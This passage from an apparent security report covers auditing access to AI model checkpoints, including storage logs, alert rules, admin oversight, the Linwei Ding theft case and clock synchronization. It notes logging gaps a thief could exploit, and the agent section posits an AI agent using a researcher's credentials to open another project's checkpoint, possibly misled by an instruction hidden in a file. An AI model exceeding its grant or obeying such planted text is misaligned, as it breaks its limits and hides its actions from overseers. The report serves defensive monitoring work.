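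Lustre can display the latest record number, each consumer's position and how long it has been idle. An alert after ten idle minutes would give staff plenty of time to fix the problem. A test account could also open a small file every minute, with an alert if the record fails to reach the SIEM, to test the mask as well as the consumer.

Backup and archiving tools often use the changelog too. Pershin (2021) submitted a patch to *lustre* that lets each consumer have a recognizable name and its own mask, so a security consumer could receive records of file opens that a backup tool doesn't need.

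### Storage Scale, WEKA and VAST

IBM Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, is another parallel file system common on supercomputers. Its file audit logging generates an event on the node that serves each operation. IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging* states that this includes access by root directly on a node. Storage Scale adds events to an append-only file, then compresses each finished file and makes it immutable for a set retention period. Administrators can exclude parts of the file system, so they need to check the exclusion list whenever someone creates a checkpoint directory.

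IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging*, which covers an older release, lists the path, node, user ID and process ID for each file open. The process ID is especially useful because an analyst can look it up in the node's process log to find the program that opened the file. For a remote client that connects through NFS, a common file-sharing protocol, the client's address is more useful.

An enabled log may still be incomplete. IBM's *File Audit Logging Unable to Log Events from Non-File System Manager Nodes* describes a bug that let only events from file system manager nodes reach the log, so a test on one of those nodes would have passed. IBM also fixed a bug that left out NFS client addresses during long workloads. Tests should therefore cover ordinary compute nodes and run for more than a few minutes.

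WEKA and VAST sell newer storage systems to AI developers. They log reads quite differently:

| System | Record of a read | Identity | Setting to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lustre | OPEN | User ID and client address | The mask, on every metadata target |
| Storage Scale | OPEN | User ID, process ID and node | Excluded parts of the file system |
| WEKA | FILEOPEN | User ID, client address and hostname | The "open" category |
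| VAST | READ or GetObject, with bytes | User ID or access key, and client address | The "Read Data" category |

According to WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, the "read" category contains only directory listings and file opens are in "open", so logging only "read" would miss the opening of a checkpoint file. WEKA also looks up a file's path when it exports the record, shortly after the operation. Many training programs write a checkpoint to a temporary directory and rename it once it is complete, so the log may show the new name for an operation that took place under the old one. The file's inode number, an internal identifier, remains the same.

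WEKA handles gaps in logging better than most. It sends periodic heartbeats and a LOST_AUDIT record with the estimated start and end of an outage. Both belong to the "session_management" category, which an administrator should turn on along with "open". All export destinations share one pipeline, and WEKA advises keeping all of them reachable, so an abandoned test destination could disrupt delivery to the SIEM.

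### Opening a file and reading its bytes

An open record shows that a program gained access to a file, but not whether the program then read all of it, one block or nothing. According to IBM's *File audit logging events' descriptions*, Storage Scale logs an OPEN event both for cksum, which reads every byte to compute a checksum, and for mmlsattr, which only displays a file's attributes.

Lustre stores its changelog on the metadata server, and file data never passes through that server. Degremont (2021) described the changelog in *Lustre log question(s)* as a log mostly of metadata changes and "definitely not the file content change".

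Lustre's job statistics partly fill this gap. If an administrator enables them, the object storage servers count the bytes each job reads and writes. With Slurm, the client takes the job number from an environment variable, which a user could change. By default, the totals also disappear after a job has been inactive for ten minutes, so monitoring software has to collect them first. The totals combine all of a job's files, but an analyst who finds that a job opened 16,384 shards and read 14 TB can be fairly confident that it read the checkpoint.

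Some storage systems record how many bytes a client reads from each file. Dell's *Isilon OneFS* lists the total bytes read since the file was opened, reported when the file closes. VAST can log every read operation, according to VAST Data's *Audited Protocol Operations*, and the company's *Audit Log Record Attributes* includes the number of bytes transferred. No listed attribute gives the position of the read within the file. An 854 MB total for an 854 MB shard probably means the client read all of it, but reading half of it twice would give the same total.

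Logging every read produces far more records than logging only opens. If each request fetches 1 MB, reading one full checkpoint generates 14 million records, compared with 16,384 for opens. Eight restarts a day would generate 112 million. VAST lets administrators set audit rules for individual views (the parts of the storage it presents to clients), so they can log reads of checkpoints but not of training data. Even then, the log can miss some reads, because a node may keep recently read data in its own memory, and a second program on that node can read this copy without sending a request to the storage system.

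### A machine, an account or a credential

With a mounted file system, the node makes the connection and its operating system attaches a numeric user ID to each operation. That ID is only as reliable as the node. Containers make it less informative, because many run as root or as one service account for a whole team. The log may then show only user 0 on a particular machine, and the analyst has to use the scheduler's records to identify the person.

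An object store normally requires a credential with every request, so its log can identify the access key, user or role behind each read. VAST records a user ID for reads over NFS and the access key for reads through its object-storage interface.

The credential recorded in an access log may not identify the person who used it. Several scripts may contain the same key, and every job on a node may use the node's role. Some tools present an object store as an ordinary directory, and the log then shows one credential for everyone who uses that directory. Developers can create a signed link that lets anyone who has it download an object until the link expires. The log records the signer, who may not be the person who downloaded the file. Issuing separate, short-lived credentials to each job avoids most of these problems.

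### Object-store logs at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two logs for its object store, S3. Server access logs record requests to a bucket, a named container for objects. CloudTrail, the general audit service, can record the same reads and writes as "data events". The main equivalents elsewhere are Google Cloud's Data Access audit logs and Microsoft Azure Storage's resource logs. None of the four records object reads by default.

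| | S3 server access logs | CloudTrail data events | Google audit logs | Azure resource logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Best effort | No failed authentications or lifecycle actions | No reads of public objects | Occasional loss possible |
| Usual delay | A few hours | About 5 minutes | Minutes or less | Minutes |
| Identity | Requester | User or role, with session details | Account's email address | Directory ID, or only the type of key |
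| List price in 2025 | Storage only | $1 per million events | $0.50 per GiB after 50 GiB a month | About $2.30 per GB in a searchable workspace |

CloudTrail is a better main source than server access logs for tracking access to checkpoints. AWS notes that those logs lack details of assumed roles and multi-factor authentication, and that some records never arrive. Records can also arrive several hours late, so a theft could finish before anyone sees them. AWS's anomaly detection service, GuardDuty, also uses CloudTrail events.

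Server access logs are still worth keeping as a supplement. They include failed authentications and restores from archive storage, which CloudTrail's data events leave out, as well as the object's size and the request's total time. The bucket that receives them can't use Object Lock, the S3 feature that prevents deletion for a set period, so the operator should copy them promptly to a locked bucket in a separate account. A newer option, delivery through CloudWatch Logs, can send them directly to other accounts, but AWS lists the same delay of a few hours.

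Google's audit logs don't include the size of a download, which appears in separate hourly usage logs. Azure's logs include the size of the response. But when a client signs in to Azure with the storage account's shared key, the log records the use of a key without identifying the user, so operators should disable shared keys for checkpoint storage.

Price is a poor reason to leave these logs off. If the example cluster saves each shard to S3 with one request, CloudTrail would charge about $0.79 a day for the 786,432 writes. But clients usually split large uploads into parts. At 64 MB a part, each shard takes 14 parts plus one request to begin and one to finish, for a total of 12.6 million events and about $12.60 a day. At 2 KB a record, logs of 786,432 writes would come to 1.6 GB a day, which would cost about $3.60 a day on Azure and stay within Google's free monthly allowance. Training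 data reads can be far more numerous, so it makes sense to start with the checkpoint bucket.

A storage system that the operator runs can guarantee audit records instead of logging on a best-effort basis. NetApp's auditing does this by default, so a requested operation can't finish until its audit record is safely stored. The trade-off is that problems with the audit system can hold up training.

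### Normal access on the example cluster

Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring how people and programs access models to detect attacks. This is easier during training because most checkpoint traffic follows a schedule. The table is for a hypothetical cluster that restarts from shared storage eight times a day, with a separate evaluation job that loads a checkpoint every six hours.

| Activity | Account | Files per day | Pattern |
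| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saves | Training | 786,432 created | 16,384 every 30 minutes, from the job's nodes |
| Clean-up | Training or storage service | Up to 786,432 removed | Whole checkpoints, oldest first |
| Restarts | Training | 131,072 opened | Every shard of the latest checkpoint, just after a restart in the scheduler's record |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | 65,536 opened | Every shard of one checkpoint, at set times |

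An ordinary day includes twelve reads of a complete checkpoint, so an alert on each one would be useless. The number of bytes read doesn't distinguish theft from evaluation either, since both need only the 2 TB of weights. The account, the node or the time is more likely to distinguish them.

### A rule for complete sets of shards

The rule below flags checkpoints that someone has read outside approved jobs. The checkpoint_reads table has one row per shard opened for reading or, in an object store, per GET request. The approved_jobs table comes from the scheduler and has one row per node for each approved training or evaluation job.

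```sql
SELECT r.checkpoint_id,
       COUNT(DISTINCT r.shard) AS shards_read,
       COUNT(DISTINCT r.uid)   AS accounts,
       MIN(r.time)             AS first_read
FROM checkpoint_reads AS r
JOIN checkpoints AS c ON c.checkpoint_id = r.checkpoint_id
LEFT JOIN approved_jobs AS a
  ON  a.uid  = r.uid
  AND a.node = r.node
  AND r.time >= a.start_time - INTERVAL '5 seconds'
  AND r.time <= COALESCE(a.end_time, r.time) + INTERVAL '5 seconds'
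WHERE a.uid IS NULL
GROUP BY r.checkpoint_id, c.shard_count
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT r.shard) >= 0.5 * c.shard_count;
```

A read counts as approved only if the account, node and time all match. A read by the training account from a login node would therefore count towards an alert. The query adds up unapproved reads across all accounts over the checkpoint's whole life, so spreading the reads over several accounts or weeks doesn't avoid the threshold.

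The alert triggers when half the shards have been accessed, which gives staff some warning before the set is complete. If the job stores several identical copies of the weights among its shards, a thief needs fewer files, so the rule should count distinct parts of the model rather than files.

Even an alert triggered when half a checkpoint has been read may come too late to prevent copying within the cluster, because one port at full speed can read a full checkpoint in about the time CloudTrail takes to deliver its data events. The outbound bandwidth limit gives defenders more time to respond by slowing any transfer out of the cluster.

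Most alerts will probably come from legitimate work that nobody added to approved_jobs. Backup software, transfers between storage systems and integrity checks all read every shard, and RAND recommends verifying weights regularly with hashes. In Storage Scale, an administrator's policy scan may also trigger alerts, because IBM lists one kind of scan among the causes of OPEN events. A researcher such as alee, who fine-tunes a model from an existing checkpoint, would trigger the rule if her project had no approval on file. A late scheduler record could also make an ordinary restart look unauthorized.

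The best response to a recurring false alarm is to approve the account involved only on specific nodes at specific times. Exempting a backup account everywhere, for example, would leave a powerful credential unmonitored.

The rule can't detect theft from within an approved job, for example by someone who adds a few lines to the evaluation program. It also misses exported models. Evaluation teams often combine the shards into a few files that contain only the weights, which are easier to copy than the original checkpoint. Each export needs its own entry in the checkpoints table and a much lower threshold.

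### Snapshots, backups and administrators

A snapshot preserves the state of a file system at one moment. If a job later deletes a checkpoint, its shards are still readable in the snapshot, often under a different path. WEKA's records include the snapshot's ID and name, so a rule can match the shards to the original checkpoint. If an administrator copies a snapshot to another system, reads of the copy won't appear in the original log. The operator therefore needs a record of who created, copied and mounted each snapshot.

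Replicas cause a similar problem in object stores because the second bucket has its own logging settings, which may still be at the default. Any new replication rule should trigger a check of the destination's logging, and an alert if the destination is outside the organization.

Lustre can exclude groups of client nodes from the changelog, and its manual suggests this for backup and archiving nodes, which would otherwise flood it with records. Anyone with access to an excluded node could read checkpoints without leaving a changelog record. If the changelog covers only checkpoints, including those nodes adds little overhead. If they can't be included, the backup system's own job and restore logs are the main substitute. RAND recommends regular backups of model weights, but its table of controls for weights has no entry for logging access to them.

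Checkpoint copies held in memory leave no record in storage logs. With a system such as TierCheck, two machines may hold the same shard, and an investigator has to rely on process logs, sign-in records and fabric traffic to find out who could have read it.

Storage administrators can bypass the file system by reading the disks directly, and can change the mask or remove the changelog consumer. Guo and colleagues say that administrators' privileges over storage generally can't be separated effectively from those over the rest of a supercomputer. Logging administrators' sessions and sending alerts for any change to audit settings both help. In rented storage, the provider's staff may have similar access.

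### Key-use logs for encrypted checkpoints

Encryption can create an access record that covers every stored copy of a checkpoint. Before saving a checkpoint, the job requests a new data key from a key management service. The service returns the data key in two forms, one ready to use and one encrypted with a master key that never leaves the service. The job encrypts the checkpoint's shards, stores the encrypted data key beside them and erases the usable one. Anyone reading the shards later has to send the encrypted data key back to the service, which checks their permission and logs the account, the time and which master key was used.

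Decrypting a checkpoint from a snapshot, replica, backup or stolen disk requires the same step. An administrator who reads the storage directly gets only encrypted data. This works best if the key service is run by a different team from the one that runs the storage, because someone who controls both could decrypt the shards and tamper with the log.

Key-use logs can also be short enough for a person to review. With one data key per checkpoint and one request per job, the example cluster would log 60 events a day: 48 new keys, 8 decryptions for restarts and 4 for evaluations. If every GPU process made its own request, a single restart would produce 16,384 events.

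The type of encryption affects whether key logs can track checkpoint reads. Encrypting whole disks protects against disk theft but leaves no useful record of key use, because the storage system decrypts the data for every client with permission to read it. S3 can use AWS's key service for each object, which ties key use to individual reads. But many customers turn on S3 Bucket Keys to reduce the number of requests to the key service, and the key log then shows the bucket instead of the object.

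A key-use record shows that an account could decrypt a checkpoint but doesn't prove that it read one. Once a job has the data key, it can decrypt any number of copies without another request, and someone with root access to one of its nodes may be able to take the key from memory. If someone later finds a stolen copy, the possible sources include every job that ever received its key and every administrator of the nodes those jobs ran on.

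## Recording what administrators and researchers do

An administrator can bypass most of the logs described so far, for example by reading a data key from a node's memory or removing Lustre's changelog consumer, so a cluster also needs to record what its administrators do. Researchers have fewer privileges, but they read checkpoints and run new code every day, so misuse of their accounts can look like ordinary work.

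| Record | What it proves | What it misses | Cost | Intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logins and privilege changes | An account connected from an address, or gained root, at a certain time | Everything the person did next | Very low | Low, though it reveals working hours and location |
| Commands and system calls | A program started, or opened a file, under an account | Work inside a program that is already running | Low for people's own commands, high for everything | Medium, because commands can contain private text |
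| Session and screen recordings | What appeared on the terminal or screen | Background work and channels outside the recorder | Low for text, high for video, very high for review | High |

### Logins, commands and recordings

Most remote logins to a cluster use SSH, an encrypted protocol for working on another machine. The SSH server logs the account, source address, time and authentication method. If the user signs in with a cryptographic key, the entry usually includes the key's fingerprint, which can distinguish two people who share an account but hold different keys.

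On Linux, people usually gain root's powers through sudo, which logs each command and the account that asked for it. An administrator who uses sudo to open a root shell leaves an entry for the shell but none for the commands typed in it. The kernel partly makes up for this with a login UID, a number it attaches to each session at login. Every program in the session inherits the number, even after the user becomes root, so a later record can link an action taken as root to a named account. Programs in a Slurm job may have no login UID, since nobody logged in to the compute node to start them. For those, the analyst needs the ordinary user ID and the scheduler's job record.

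Command records come from the kernel. A program has to ask the kernel to open a file or start another program, and each request is a system call. The Linux audit system compares these calls with a list of rules and logs the matches. A minimal set for login nodes might be:

```text
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve,execveat -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -F key=people
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/etc/audit/ -F perm=wa -F key=audit-config
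--loginuid-immutable
-e 2
```

The first rule logs every program that a logged-in person starts, and a full rule set would repeat it for 32-bit programs. The second logs changes to the audit settings. The last two lines stop anyone, including root, from changing the audit rules or a session's login UID until the next restart.

Most of the reduction in log volume comes from limiting the first rule to people. Suppose monitoring scripts start 20 programs a minute on each of the example cluster's 2,048 nodes. Logging them all would produce 59 million records a day, or 59 GB at 1 KB each. If 200 people each run 500 commands a day, their records total only 100 MB.

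A newer method, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks them for safety before running them. Tools such as Falco and Tetragon use eBPF to filter events inside the kernel and add the container's name, which helps on Kubernetes. Both methods can lose records when events arrive faster than the software can read them, so the count of lost records needs an alert. Linux can also halt a machine that fails to log, but an alert is probably better on compute nodes, since one halted node can stop a whole training job.

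Command records don't capture code that runs inside an existing program. If a researcher starts Python and types instructions into it, the audit log has one entry, for starting Python. A rule for file opens would also record the files Python opened, but data loaders open so many files that the rule should cover only sensitive directories, such as those with checkpoints.

A session recorder saves terminal text with its timing, so a reviewer can replay the session. Terminal text might take 5 MB per person per day, or 1 GB for 200 people. Screen video at 1 Mb/s would take 3.6 GB per person over eight hours, or 720 GB for all 200. Reviewing the recordings is harder than storing them. Those 200 people would produce 1,600 hours of recordings a day, and five reviewers who each watched for six hours at four times normal speed would cover only 120 of those hours. Recordings are therefore mainly useful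 after another source has identified a session to review.

NIST's session audit control, reproduced in *AU-14 Session Audit*, requires organizations to consult legal counsel when developing session auditing.

### A design for privileged access

Suppose an engineer with the user name bkim has to repair a node at 03:00. The design below would record each step.

An administrator signs in under her own name with a hardware key, because a shared "admin" account would leave every later record unclear about who acted. She logs in through a gateway host, the only machine from which compute nodes accept administrator logins. Guo and Tomlinson put authentication of both users and administrators in the access zone, so the gateway belongs there.

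The administrator enters the repair ticket at the gateway's prompt for a reason, and a colleague approves root access to that node for four hours. At eight failures a day, the example cluster would need about 2,900 such approvals a year, many of them at night, and people who approve that often will stop reading the requests. An operator could set the gateway to approve a request automatically if the fault-detection software opened the ticket and the scheduler has already taken the node out of service. Access to a node with a running job, or to a storage server, would still need a second person's approval.

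After approval, the gateway issues an SSH certificate that expires in four hours. SSH checks the certificate only at login, so the gateway also has to close any session still open when the certificate expires. The gateway records the terminal and sends the recording to storage that bkim can't change.

BMC logins need the same treatment. Through a BMC, an administrator can restart a server, watch its console and boot it from a different disk image, while the server's operating system may log only a sudden loss of power. Many BMCs come with one local administrator account, and operators often set the same password on all of them. In a 2,048-node cluster, many people would know that password. Connecting BMCs to the company's identity system is safer, as is having the gateway hold a different password for each BMC and log who uses it. Many BMCs have little space for logs and overwrite old entries,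 so they should forward entries as they occur.

Storage consoles are few, but each gives access to every checkpoint. A login there without a matching approval should trigger an alert at once.

The people who review these logs shouldn't be the administrators who appear in them, and neither group should be able to delete entries alone. Software can do much of the review by checking that every root session on a node matches a gateway session and that every gateway session matches an approval. A root session with no match may mean someone used the BMC console or found another way in. Staff need an emergency account for gateway outages, and any use of it should alert the reviewers and require a written explanation the next day.

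A rented cluster has a further set of administrators, the provider's own staff, whose logins appear only in the provider's records.

### Notebooks, remote editors and long sessions

Applying the same design to research would be expensive and would probably fail, because research sessions have no clear beginning or end. In a Jupyter notebook, a researcher types code into cells in a web browser, and a process on the cluster called a kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel) runs it. The kernel can keep running for days after the browser closes, and the audit log records only one program start for what may be hundreds of experiments. Remote editors such as Visual Studio Code install a helper program on the node that opens terminals, edits files and runs extensions, all through one SSH login.

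Network monitors at supercomputing centers could not read encrypted SSH sessions, and intruders were logging in with passwords stolen at other sites. Around 2010, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California modified its SSH server to send session content to Zeek, then named Bro, which checked it for signs of a stolen account. In 2024 Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications proposed a design for auditing Jupyter, whose encrypted and changing protocol is hard for Zeek to read.

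A modified SSH server has to be modified again after every security update, which is one reason gateways and eBPF have largely replaced it. Recent versions of Jupyter's server can produce structured events when a kernel starts or someone saves a file, but these events don't include the code in the cells. Jupyter's default Python kernel keeps a history of that code, but in a file the user can edit.

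For most research, it seems better to record when researchers open or move something valuable than to record the work itself. The operator would log who started each notebook, link it to a Slurm job or Kubernetes pod, and log every checkpoint it opens and every transfer out of the cluster. Saving the code of each notebook cell makes sense for a few projects with direct access to the most sensitive weights. None of these records would show a researcher copying a model's design by reading it on the screen.

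### User activity monitoring on classified systems

The US government goes much further on its classified networks. In 2011, Executive Order 13587 required agencies to set up insider threat programs, and in 2012 a White House memorandum required them to monitor and audit user activity on classified networks, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019).

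A 2014 directive, CNSSD 504, defined user activity monitoring (UAM) as the technical means to watch and log what a person does, at any moment, on every device with access to US government information. NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, from the National Insider Threat Task Force, lists five minimum capabilities:

- keystroke monitoring
- full application content, such as email, chat, and data imports and exports
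- screen capture
- file shadowing, which tracks a document after its name or location changes
- attribution of all this data to a specific user

Agencies should also feed the data into a system that can identify anomalous behavior. ODNI (2021) describes how a program matures from monitoring at least one classified network to monitoring all of them. The program includes signed agreements from cleared employees, banners notifying users of the monitoring, and limits on access to the results.

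The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) is addressed to executive agencies. Its rules don't apply to a company's commercial training cluster, though a company that handles classified work has separate obligations on the systems it uses for that work.

AI developers have mostly described controls on access. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards require two people to authorize access to model weights. In 2024, OpenAI described a service that grants staff temporary access and can require several approvers. Both measures create records that can be traced to a named person, the fifth UAM capability, but neither records keystrokes or screens.

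RAND's newer framework, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues place insider threat programs at the third of its five security levels, which they think leading developers can likely start on now. They put government-standard vetting of staff at the top two levels, where they expect security measures to change how the whole organization works.

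### The Linwei Ding case

Google's practice is better documented than other companies' because prosecutors described it in court. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, Google logged certain data transfers out of its network, including uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It also logged employees' badge scans, two-factor sign-ins and the addresses they logged in from. Automated tools and analysts regularly checked these records for contradictions, such as a login from one place and a badge scan in another.

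The indictment's account of December 2023 shows how long some of the records went unread:

| Event | Record | When someone examined it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads to a personal account, May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023 | Network activity history | About December 29, 2023 |
| A colleague scans Ding's badge at the office while Ding is in China | Badge log and entrance video | About December 29, 2023 |
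| Uploads to a second personal account, December 2, 2023 | Data transfer log | By December 8, 2023 |
| Files in the personal accounts | The accounts themselves | January 13, 2024, by the FBI with a warrant |

Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author and so evaded the company's internal security systems (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The activity history still recorded the uploads. UAM's file shadowing might also have missed the PDFs because they were new files, but screen capture could have shown the copying to anyone who reviewed the recording.

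Google detected the December 2 uploads within six days. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. According to The Wire China, a tip about his startup pitch in Beijing led Google to search his earlier activity three weeks later. Many of the uploaded files' names matched internal code names for Google's AI chips.

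During those three weeks, Ding booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. He also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and so after the interview, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). An earlier search of his history wouldn't have recovered files that had left Google months before, but it might have stopped the download. The FBI searched for evidence on January 6, eight days after Google's discovery. At the same pace, a review on December 8 would have led to a search by December 16.

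The first upload was 587 days old when Google found it. If Google had kept only one year of activity history, the first seven months of uploads would have been missing.

The scale of the theft also took time to establish. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files and the superseding indictment more than 1,000, according to the Justice Department. After the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

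The records were better evidence of what Ding took than of why he took it. In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). The seven theft convictions remain. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

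In this case, the useful signal was the transfer to a personal account, and access logs would have been a poor source of alerts. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). If so, an engineer opening them would have looked normal.

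### AI agents with a researcher's credentials

Ding's records referred to Ding, but when an AI agent uses someone's credentials, the logs can attribute the agent's actions to that person. Suppose alee gives an agent her SSH key and asks it to find out why a fine-tuning job failed. At 03:12, while she is asleep, the agent opens a checkpoint that belongs to another project. The login record, login UID, command log and storage log all show alee. An investigator can't tell from them whether she asked for this, the agent decided to do it, or an instruction hidden in a file misled the agent. If the agent starts others to help, they also appear as alee.

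To restore attribution, the agent needs an identity of its own and the record needs to show the delegation. An entry for the same event could then look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-18T03:12:07Z",
  "subject": "alee",
  "actor": "agent/debug-helper",
  "actor_version": "model and tool versions",
  "run": "r-7f21",
  "parent_run": "r-7e90",
  "grant": "read logs of job 88213",
  "grant_expires": "2026-11-18T06:00:00Z",
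  "action": "open",
  "target": "checkpoint 41200, project B"
}
```

The subject is the person the agent works for, and the actor is the program that made the request. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, defines both and can nest actors to show a chain of delegation. The run number distinguishes two copies of the same agent, and the parent run shows which agent started this one. The grant is the most useful field here because it shows at once that alee's request didn't cover project B's checkpoint. A system that enforced the grant would have refused the agent's request.

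The service that issues the credentials has to fill in these fields, since an agent could give a false name or repeat one from a prompt. For the same reason, the software that runs the agent should produce the log of instructions and tool calls.

File systems are harder to fix because Lustre and similar systems have no place for a second identity beside the numeric user ID. The operator can assign each agent run its own user ID from a reserved range and keep a dated table of which run had which number. This takes some administration, but it also lets the operator give alee's agent different file permissions from hers, whereas an agent that shares her user ID can read everything she can.

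### Privacy, trust and whether monitoring works

Employees' legal rights limit what a developer can record. EU data protection law requires monitoring to have a lawful basis and to be proportionate to its purpose. In Germany, works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff. New York requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. If a developer has offices in several countries, a recording policy written for one may be unlawful in another. Login and gateway records are fairly easy to justify, but continuous capture of keystrokes and screens is much harder to justify because it also picks up medical appointments, messages to a union and complaints about a manager.

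The effect on research is harder to measure. Researchers who know that someone may replay their sessions might avoid odd experiments or move rough work to unmonitored machines, which would leave the security team with less information than before. They might also hesitate to report a safety problem. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) treats whistleblower protection as part of an insider threat program and recommends stricter safeguards for more intrusive monitoring, such as deleting sensitive data after a fixed period unless someone has linked it to a threat, and considering human review before a decision that could harm an employee. It also describes oversight reviews by an organization outside the program. A company could adopt these government practices without adopting the keystroke logging.

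Recordings are themselves worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey certain insights. An archive of researchers' screens would therefore hold a large share of a company's secrets in one place, and keystroke logs would also hold passwords. Recording only privileged sessions keeps the archive small. Each recording should be encrypted, and opening one should require two people and be logged.

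Security teams rightly reply that insiders already have legitimate access, so the company has few ways to catch them besides monitoring. But there is only weak evidence that monitoring catches them early. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secrets from a classified network online for months until April 2023, more than ten years after the White House memorandum. His superiors had warned him twice in 2022 about his handling of classified information. The leak became known when the documents spread on social media. Logs then helped the FBI identify him within days by showing that he had opened one of the leaked documents and searched for the word "leak".

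Similarly, in a 2024 study of 1,921 cases of workplace fraud, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43%, more than three times the share of any other method. Fraud differs from the theft of model weights, and the figures leave out both insiders deterred by monitoring and thefts that nobody noticed. Malicious insiders are also hard to detect with automated alerts because they are very rare among thousands of honest employees.

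On this evidence, detailed records are much better for reconstructing an insider's actions than for detecting them. That favors keeping complete login, privilege and transfer logs for everyone, but recording sessions only for privileged access. Colleagues are the most likely source of the first tip, so their goodwill also matters for security. After a tip or an alert such as the one on December 2, the investigator should search the person's whole history the same day.

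## Synchronizing clocks and rebuilding a timeline

Searching a person's history brings together records from many machines, each stamped by its own machine's clock. A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and a reference time at a given moment. Drift is how fast the offset changes. Uncertainty is the largest offset the clock could plausibly have, given its last comparison with a better clock and the time since then.

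Most computer clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, whose frequency is commonly off by 20 parts per million. A clock with that error gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day (0.00002 × 86,400 seconds). Two nodes drifting in opposite directions at that rate would be about 24 seconds apart after a week.

Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, cite a 2007 study in which only 74% of about 8,000 web servers were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. They also checked published intrusion detectors that use host logs and found none with a stated numeric limit on the remaining clock error between machines.

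### How NTP and PTP estimate the offset

Most machines correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The client, here a node, exchanges two messages with a time server and notes four times:

```text
T1  client sends a request        (client's clock)
T2  server receives the request   (server's clock)
T3  server sends a reply          (server's clock)
T4  client receives the reply     (client's clock)

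offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2
delay  = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)
```

These formulas come from the protocol's specification, *RFC 5905* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010). A positive offset means the server's clock is ahead of the client's.

The offset formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. Suppose both clocks are exactly right, but the request takes 5 ms because of a queue in a switch and the reply takes 1 ms. If the server needs 1 ms to respond, the four times are 0, 5, 6 and 7 ms. The formula gives an offset of 2 ms, although the true offset is zero. The error is half the difference between the two trip times. The client can't detect it, because a real 2 ms offset with two 3 ms trips would produce the same four numbers.

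The client can still calculate the worst case. If one trip took up the whole 6 ms delay, the estimate would be off by half of that, 3 ms. NTP tracks the root delay, which is the total delay along the chain of servers back to the reference clock. It also keeps an allowance for other errors, the root dispersion, which typically grows by 15 microseconds per second between measurements. The maximum error is the root dispersion plus half the root delay.

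This maximum can be far larger than the offset that NTP software displays. In a sample status report from chrony, a widely used NTP program, the last measured offset is 7 microseconds (µs). The root delay is 13.6 ms and the root dispersion 1.1 ms, so the clock could be wrong by as much as 7.9 ms. An investigator needs the maximum error, so the operator should save it regularly for every machine.

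The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) uses the same arithmetic but removes two large sources of error. The network card stamps each timing packet in hardware, so a busy operating system can't delay the stamp. Switches called transparent clocks write into the packet how long they held it, and the client subtracts that time. This works only if every switch on the path does this. In a test by Meta (2022), the measured offset rose from no more than 100 nanoseconds to about 400 microseconds when one transparent clock was off.

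InfiniBand doesn't carry PTP messages (Elbakoury and Sharma, *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Nodes on an InfiniBand fabric get their time over the management network instead.

### Measured accuracy and what security work needs

Meta, then Facebook, tested NTP programs in its data centers against a device with its own atomic clock. The older program, ntpd, had errors ranging from −10 to +3 ms. Chrony stayed within 200 µs, and usually within 100 µs with hardware timestamps. With PTP, Meta measured a total error of about 92 ns and calculated that a window of 436 ns would contain the true time with more than 99.9999% confidence.

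*Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) reports that Google's software keeps network cards within 10 ns of each other by having each card compare its time with randomly chosen peers. For rented AWS machines, *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) gives error bounds of about 80 µs with NTP and 20 µs with the PTP hardware clock.

Li, Dukkipati and colleagues note, however, that clock synchronization systems with good average precision can still have wide uncertainty when links or devices fail or temperatures change. In *Syncwise*, Lei (2026) similarly criticizes Firefly because its averaging gives no tight bound on the worst-case error.

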